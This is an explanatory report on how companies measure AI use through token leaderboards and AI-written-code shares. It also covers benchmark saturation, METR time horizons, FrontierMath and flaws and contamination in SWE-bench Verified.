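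This engineer wasn't trying to win, so a ranking can change the behaviour of people far below the top if they fear being at the bottom.

An engineer at Salesforce described a desktop display showing each person's spending on AI next to an expected minimum of $100 for Claude Code and $70 for the code editor Cursor. Engineers could also look up what any colleague spent. Some checked these figures and aimed to spend slightly more than average, and some had AI build projects unrelated to their jobs.

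When people aim above the average, the average rises. If everyone at a company spent 10 percent more each month than the previous month's average, spending would nearly double in seven months, even if nobody wanted to spend the most and the official minimum never changed.

The evidence for these episodes varies in strength:

| Company | Company statements and announcements | Accounts from anonymous employees |
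|---|---|---|
| Meta | An employee built the leaderboard and closed it | Wasteful work at the top of the board; outages from careless AI code |
| Amazon | KiroRank was a trial version and has closed; Treadwell told staff not to use AI for its own sake | Pointless agent tasks; managers watching token counts; deliberate cheating |
| Microsoft | None in Orosz's report | Dashboards of tokens and AI-written code; one engineer's padding |
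| Salesforce | It now promotes a measure of work that AI completes | Expected minimum spending; projects built only to use tokens |

Employees at several companies independently admitted to padding, so it clearly happened, but how common it was is unknown. Total token counts can't show its extent, because a useful agent working all night can use as many tokens as a pointless one. The amount of coverage is also a poor guide, because many later articles repeat the same few original reports.

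### What the companies measure now

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that Meta changed its guidance in September, telling engineers it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification, saying the company had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees saw it as a real change. Long Yue (龙玥) reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* that Meta had been tracking token use among hundreds of measures in its performance system. Managers are now supposed to consider the quality and speed of the work, and the complexity and scope of the problems.

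This gives managers more room for judgement, as critics of targets want. But quality and complexity are hard to compare across thousands of engineers, which is why companies started counting tokens.

Amazon replaced its token ranking with a metric called "normalised deployments". The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes this as a measure of useful AI-generated code. But Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* uses the same term for deployments relative to developer time. If Amazon has kept that definition, the metric measures whether code reached customers, not whether they benefited from it.

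Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a closely related measure, cost per deployment. Teams that received more emergency alerts had lower costs per deployment, because fixing an emergency often requires a deployment. A team could therefore look more efficient by releasing faulty software and repairing it. The researchers recognise that such work may not be the most useful to customers. They also recommend measuring teams rather than individuals, which at least removes engineers' reason to compete with each other on the count.

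Salesforce has introduced Agentic Work Units, a count of the tasks that AI agents complete. A completed task is closer to a result than a token is, but engineers could still raise the count by splitting one task into several or giving agents tasks that nobody needs.

Other companies now worry about spending too much. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. According to SemiAnalysis, employees can ask for more, and Uber decides case by case. A cap limits spending, but neither a low nor a high token count shows that someone worked well.

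Shopify has kept its numbers visible while trying to remove the competition. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" and can cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are building. He told Orosz that it is more useful to see whose individual tokens cost the most, because those people have turned out to be doing interesting, in-depth work. Shopify uses the count to decide whom to ask, so an engineer who padded it would mostly just have to explain the usage.

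### The case for pushing people to use AI

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia profits when other companies use more tokens, which is a reason to treat his view with caution. But if AI multiplies what an expensive engineer can do, an engineer who uses little of it may be wasting far more than the tokens would cost.

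By Huang's figures, an extra $250,000 on top of a $500,000 salary raises the cost by half, so output has to rise by at least half to justify it. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is 5 to 10 times as productive. If that is accurate, the spending is well worth it. But that engineer may be unusually good at knowing what to delegate, and ordering a colleague to spend as much would increase token use without teaching that skill. In an April memo, Bosworth told employees that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

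A more modest argument for targets is that they help people learn a new tool. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. He also warns that people told to use more of a resource will do so. A tool often slows people down while they learn it, even if it will save them time later, so an engineer with a deadline may keep putting off learning it.

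This argument supports only some kinds of target. A rule that everyone should try an AI tool each week gives a reluctant engineer a reason to start and no reason to waste tokens after that. A leaderboard rewards additional use without limit, so it gives the strongest incentive to people who already use AI heavily and need the least encouragement. The argument also suggests that a target should end once people have learned the tool, because after that it can only encourage use they would not have chosen.

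DORA accepts part of this defence. Its *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) says that a leaderboard can encourage hesitant developers to experiment and can reveal skilled users who could teach others. About 30 percent of the developers DORA surveyed had little or no trust in AI's output, so some still needed persuading. But Conaway concludes that the harms largely outweigh the benefits. Employees may pad their counts, accept poor code without careful review, or hide their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. Hiding prompts would defeat the aim of learning, because the people who had learned the most would have a reason not to share what they knew.

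Conaway relies mostly on reasoning, supported by news reports and commentary rather than a new study. His assessment is persuasive about individual leaderboards, which create an obvious incentive to hide prompts. It is less persuasive against a low, short-term target for whole teams, and Conaway himself suggests looking at token use by team, application or type of task.

### Data on tokens and output

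In April, The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* noted that nobody had published hard numbers to support the productivity claims. The data since then are still limited.

Conaway cites the writer Adnan Masood's claim that the teams with the highest token budgets often deliver only slightly more software at ten times the cost. Even if that is true, the spending isn't necessarily wasteful. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and raises token spending from $100 to $1,000, the total cost rises by 6 percent, so a 10 percent rise in useful output would more than pay for it. But Meta's top user, at $1.4 million in a month, would have needed to do the work of more than 90 such engineers to justify the cost.

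An Amazon Science article comes closest to relating AI use to output inside one of these companies. Researchers followed software teams for nine months and recorded what share of each team used Q Developer, an AI coding tool, each week. They compared each team with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all teams. Early results indicated that using the tool sped up both merged code reviews and deployments, though the article doesn't say by how much. A team may use the tool more in weeks when it has more code to write, which would make the tool seem more effective than it is.

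This study supports getting people to adopt a tool, but it counts users rather than tokens. A team could benefit greatly from its first million tokens and hardly at all from its next billion. Deployments are also only partial evidence of value, because Chen and Stratton found many more pull requests after companies adopted agents but no significant rise in finished work.

A simple comparison of heavy and light users would not settle the question either, because skilled engineers may find more uses for AI and some projects need more tokens than others. By Goodhart's law, even a strong correlation found when nobody rewarded token use could disappear once a leaderboard did.

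### The share of code written by AI

Some companies instead set targets for the share of code written with AI. This seems closer to a measure of output than token counts are, since the code at least ends up in the product. According to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, one Meta organisation wanted 65 percent of its engineers to write more than 75 percent of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026. Another aimed for 50 to 80 percent AI-assisted code, although a manager there said the team was not tracking this with metrics.

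By September, according to the memo that Long Yue describes, AI agents assisted with 93 percent of code changes at Meta. The share of changes that AI assists with can be much larger than the share of lines it writes. Suppose an engineer makes ten changes of 100 lines each, and AI writes ten lines in nine of them. AI has assisted with 90 percent of the changes but written only 9 percent of the code. Two companies can therefore use the phrase "AI-written code" to mean very different things.

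Measuring the share of lines written by AI rewards verbosity, as the old line count did. Suppose AI and people each write 1,000 lines, so the AI share is 50 percent. If AI had used 3,000 lines for the same features, its share would be 75 percent, with no added benefit to users.

Neither share measures how much software the company finished, how long people spent checking the AI's work, or whether the code lasted. A company that reports 90 percent may have doubled its output or kept it the same. Code deleted a week later can count as much as code that runs for years. The figure does show how far AI has entered daily work, which helps in deciding how to review code or train new staff.

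Adoption is already at 93 percent, so a target could hardly raise it much further, and Meta's memo says that adoption is not itself the goal. Supporters can take the high rate as evidence that the push worked, though AI models also improved greatly during the push, and engineers may have adopted them without any target.

### What would show that a usage target paid off

The companies that dropped their leaderboards could learn from the change, as Moldon and colleagues did from GitHub's. If token use fell sharply and teams finished as much as before, the extra tokens had probably contributed nothing. If formerly reluctant engineers kept using AI after the counting stopped, the target may have helped them learn. Meta and Amazon have the records to check this, though both made other changes around the same time.

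A company would need a comparison group to find out whether a usage target causes people to learn faster. It could give a random half of its teams a target for three months, then remove it and follow all the teams for another six. It should measure finished work that customers use, after subtracting the cost of tokens and any extra hours. Token counts during the first three months would show only that people responded to the target. If the target does speed up learning, the gains should be largest among people who had rarely used AI, since they had the most to learn.

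The teams without a target would probably catch up eventually, so the benefit would be a head start. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each cost $15,000 a month, and a target gets them a 5 percent gain in output three months sooner. If their output is worth what they cost, the head start is worth $2.25 million. An extra $170 a month in tokens for each engineer would cost $510,000 over the three months, so the target would pay for itself. If competition pushed the extra spending to $1,000 a month each, the tokens would cost $3 million, and the company would lose money even though people had learned something useful from the target.

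## When a benchmark stops telling the best models apart

Unlike a token count, a benchmark score cannot rise past 100 percent. As models improve, the best ones cluster near that limit, until a small lead may be due only to chance. This is a problem for people who defend benchmarks as targets, because their best evidence is that benchmarks rank models reliably.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem across 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest score achievable in practice. That maximum may be below 100 percent, for instance because some of the official answers are wrong. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far below the maximum, the benchmark has only *stagnated*. For example, five models might all score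 about 30 percent on a hard test, and a new training method might separate them again. The definition does not depend on human performance, since models can all beat people and still differ from one another.

### An index of crowding at the top

Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical size of a chance gap. The index S is close to 1 when the real gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. For a test scored by accuracy, the standard error is

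SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

Normally m would be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, so m is 20. If the first model scores 95 percent and the fifth 93 percent, the standard error is 7.5 points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which is very high. If they score 80 and 50 percent, the index is only 0.01. Other choices of m give very different answers:

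| Value of m for 400 questions | Index for 95% and 93% | Index for 80% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the number of questions) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 (the study's choice) | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 400 (the usual formula) | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The researchers ran the same check on their real data. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 when they ignored the number of questions and 0.92 when they used all of them. But of the 60 benchmarks, which they had sorted into five levels of saturation, only 14 stayed at the same level in the first case and 11 in the second. As the table shows, a larger m lowers the index for every benchmark, which changes their levels but mostly preserves their order. The index is therefore useful for comparing how crowded benchmarks are, but unreliable for counting how many are saturated.

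The labels can also mislead in the other direction. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, which gave an index of 0.92. Using all 500 questions in the formula would reduce the index to 0.14, which counts as low. But R would be only 1.4, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require to call a difference statistically significant.

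Both formulas probably overstate the noise somewhat, because they treat the two models as if they had answered different questions, when both answered the same ones. If the models also tend to fail on the same questions, as Mania and colleagues found for image models, comparing them question by question is more precise than the formulas imply.

### Which benchmarks saturate

By the study's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. The usual formula would have given a smaller number. The 29 include some benchmarks on which scores have merely stagnated, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79 percent.

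Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55 percent were saturated, compared with 43 percent of those less than two years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the benchmarks' features, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Age is a plausible cause, since developers have had longer to tune their models to an old test. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated. Scores of 95 and 93 percent give an index of 0.97 on a test with 100 questions and 0.70 on one with 10,000.

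Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, mostly because they were newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

The study also concludes that keeping test questions private gives little protection against saturation, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. That sample is too small to show whether secrecy helps a benchmark last. Secrecy is meant to stop models from learning the answers, and a private test can still saturate because models have become good at the task.

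### A mastered skill or a flawed test

Saturation can be good news, because if a test is valid and the best models all score near its ceiling, they can probably do what it tests, and researchers can move on to something harder. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, name two causes that often operate together: models have become more competent, and many test sets have probably ended up in their training data. A high score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue that crowding at the top doesn't prove a benchmark invalid but makes small differences in score weak evidence of differences in ability.

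Akhtar and colleagues found documented flaws, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. The flawed benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, so people had had more time to find their flaws.

Errors in a benchmark can create a false ceiling on scores. If 2 percent of the tasks are broken, every model may stop at 98 percent, and METR (2026) points out that nobody could then measure which models are 99 percent reliable. The ceiling can be much lower, as with SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected working code.

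Testing a model on new questions is the best way to check whether it relies on shortcuts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI recognised that exposure to past flaws might have affected the result, so it also tested Astra on newly built benchmarks.

According to the same announcement, Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9 percent. But it scored only 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). Astra could solve nearly all the puzzles, but not with the standard harness. Any claim that a benchmark is saturated should therefore include the test conditions.

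### Real progress on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in March 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

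The test itself changed during this period. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. In June, it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

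The correction can explain only part of the rise since March. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. Even if Epoch had removed none of those 18 and all 12 corrected problems had become additional successes, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 30 of 41, or 73 percent, still far below Astra's score.

The errors may also have made the models look more limited than they were. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that even if it ran all the models it had tested repeatedly, together they would solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath. Some of the remaining problems may have had wrong reference answers.

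OpenAI's role is another reason for suspicion. It paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If this access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the withheld problems, a difference that was not statistically significant. Astra's result is even harder to explain by access. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least all but one of the withheld problems that remained after Epoch removed some from the benchmark. At least 13 remained, even if all the removed problems were withheld ones.

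Astra has also solved problems that had no answer to leak. Before its release, it solved ten major open problems in mathematics, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Tier 4 saturated mainly because models became much better at mathematics.

Even so, Tier 4 can't show how much further the best models have to go. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a harder test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra resolved 3 percent, or about two problems. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. The new test leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but models with low scores are hard to tell apart, because solving one more problem, perhaps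 by luck, would raise a score like Astra's by half.

### A test that ran out of long tasks

METR's time horizon is a measure without a maximum score, but it can still run out of hard tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in its collection, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

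chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model fails half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31; the other times were estimates. No task took longer than 30 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than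 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To narrow the interval, METR needs more tasks that the model fails.

Without very long tasks, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve flatter. A flatter curve falls to 50 percent success at a longer task length, and there were no very long tasks to show whether it should have fallen sooner. Perfect results on the short tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

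Other reasonable choices also changed the estimates. Using different curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 percent, to about 7 hours, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of work, so the drop probably reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter rather than cheating.

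The task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80 percent of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high, because unusually long estimates are more likely to contain upward errors. METR's rough correction for this would reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

The measure still shows long-term progress. Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5.3 hours, above the upper end of the interval for OpenAI's o3 from the previous year, about 3.4 hours. But Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Opus 4.6, had an interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours, and the two models' intervals overlap heavily. Because both models took the same tasks, the overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing them. Even allowing for this, METR (2026) thinks it makes little sense to care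 whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

METR has tried to keep up by adding tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. Less than a month later, METR used the expanded collection to test Opus 4.6, which was already too capable for it to measure well. The new tasks also made progress appear faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

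In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A METR employee had already written, in a reply to the critique *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that METR's task collection could not accurately measure Opus 4.6. He added that MirrorCode, a test of longer coding tasks that METR was building with Epoch, seemed to have become partly saturated during its development. MirrorCode still had room for higher scores in July, when the best model scored 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

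Adding much longer tasks would be expensive. If METR paid three people to do each of 40 new tasks, and each task took 40 hours, the work would take 4,800 hours in total. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, this would cost $720,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or testing models.

Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that time remains a good measure of difficulty for very long projects. A programmer usually has to fix a bug alone, but a team can divide a year of software work into many shorter jobs. If AI agents can divide the work the same way, a model that reliably handles two-week jobs might finish the whole project, and a longer time horizon would mean little.

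### Many benchmarks on one scale

One response to saturation is to combine benchmarks, so that harder ones take over when easier ones fill up. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that Epoch AI set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

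expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 4, and both have a slope of 1. Four models, each 2 points more capable than the last, would score as follows:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Models C and D are less than 2 points apart on the easy benchmark but 38 points apart on the hard one. The easy benchmark separates models A and B better. Because some models have been tested on both benchmarks, the method can place all four on the same scale. It could compare model A with model D even if A had been tested only on the easy benchmark and D only on the hard one. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers, but only the units differ.

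This keeps the record of progress continuous when researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a new one on which scores start low. It also makes a change in the pace of progress easier to notice. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

But the index still needs at least one benchmark that the best models have not mastered. If a model scored 100 percent on both tests in the table, a capability of 10 would fit the scores about as well as a capability of 50. Epoch acknowledges that the index also inherits most of its benchmarks' limitations. Combining many tests reduces the effect of luck, because a model is unlikely to be lucky on all of them. It doesn't remove the effect of gaming if a developer trains for all the popular tests, just as averaging four quarters doesn't correct the score of a team that games every quarter.

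A single number can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra first on the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On an index built only from software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A software company that chose by the general index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

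The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two possible explanations and leaves the question open. Models may have some general ability, rather like IQ in people, in which case a higher index should also mean better performance on new kinds of work. Or companies may be collecting training data for each subject separately and improving performance in all of them at the same time. A higher index would then be much weaker evidence of performance on work that nobody has trained models for.

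### Building tests with room left

The older reasoning benchmarks used only text, took experts a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and contained problems that experts could solve better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this combination no longer works and that designers must give up at least one part of it. In one informal test, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The test was still short and easy to grade, but the best models in spring 2026 got about 40 percent right.

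Benchmarks could use more realistic tasks if they gave up easy grading, but people may then disagree about whether a model succeeded. Epoch suggests using contests and professions that already have ways to judge such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Few kinds of work have such well-tested criteria, and expert judges are slower and more expensive than a grading program.

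## What a passing score on SWE-bench shows

Software repairs are easier to grade than most professional work because a program's own tests can check them in minutes. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade models and became the standard benchmark for AI coding. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a 70 percent score in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the tests check and whether the model had already been exposed to the answers.

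### From a fixed bug to a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from problems that people had already solved. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

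A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After it produces a patch (a set of changes to the code), the grader runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check that the problem is gone. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The patch must pass all of these tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

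The method produces thousands of realistic tasks with little labour, but it uses the tests for a purpose the developers never intended. They wrote the tests for one particular fix, often after discussing it with colleagues, and the model has access to neither the fix nor the discussion.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the setting. Their test checks for a warning about this, in the exact words they had agreed on while reviewing the fix. A model would fail if it made the setting work, or if it retired the setting but worded the warning differently.

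### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them in 2024. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was, and again for how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, OpenAI dropped the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI dropped 68.3 percent of the tasks, some for both reasons and some for other problems. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

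GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 16 percent on the original SWE-bench. Verified contains fewer long tasks, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks that reviewers had judged equally difficult, so the review probably removed many tasks that were impossible rather than just hard.

The surviving tasks cover a narrow range of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from the web framework Django and that 87 percent are bug fixes. Reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90 percent of the tasks within an hour. The score also depends on the harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3 percent with one harness and 70.2 percent with another. Ganhotra's director should therefore read 70 percent as the result for one model with one harness,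 on small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious flaws:

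| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flaws | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can solve the problem perfectly, give its function a different name, and fail before the tests check what the code does.

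One task from the mathematics library sympy has tests that are too wide. It is based on a pull request that fixed three separate problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks in its audit, or 16 percent of the 500. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362. Brand and Denain had earlier checked 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems had all failed. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of Verified was flawed. OpenAI's estimate is probably better, because OpenAI reviewed more tasks and had several reviewers check each one.

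If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and a model with 81 percent would have solved nearly everything that was solvable. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Two models could therefore reach the same score in very different ways:

| | Sound tasks solved (of 418) | Flawed tasks passed (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
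| Model A | 404 | 0 | 81% |
| Model B | 373 | 31 | 81% |

Model A fails 14 of the sound tasks and Model B fails 45, more than three times as many. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent is also hard to interpret, because it amounts to 30 tasks and could in principle have come entirely from flawed tasks.

### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests how a model can pass an almost impossible task. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 and decided to include it. The model had evidently learned this from Django's public release notes.

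OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for every task in Verified, and had GPT-5 question three models from three companies for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix changed, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

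GPT-5 had the answers, so it might have revealed them. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. Those examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They don't show how many tasks, because OpenAI published examples rather than rates. They also don't show how many points each model gained, because a model that can recite a fix when pressed might have solved the task anyway. The evidence doesn't imply that anyone cheated, since popular open-source code is ordinary training material.

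Having seen the answer helps a model most when the tests are unfair. If a task is sound, a model that can fix the bug gains little from it. On the pylint task, though, such a model passes only if it knows the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass for this reason. It concluded that rising scores on Verified increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting those scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

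### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* at Scale AI with both problems in mind. To limit contamination, they used open-source projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and they bought private code from startups. To make the tests fairer, they had people add to each task a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests expected. The tasks were also larger, with original fixes averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across about two files in the first SWE-bench.

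Pro has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 276 come from the startups' code, and 858 stay private. Researchers can later use the private tasks to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public tasks and 15.7 percent of the startup tasks. Contamination or harder code could explain the gap, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

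OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of that rise may come from better set-ups rather than better models. Deng and colleagues list 43.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with versions available in September 2025, so the starting point probably depends on how a model was run.

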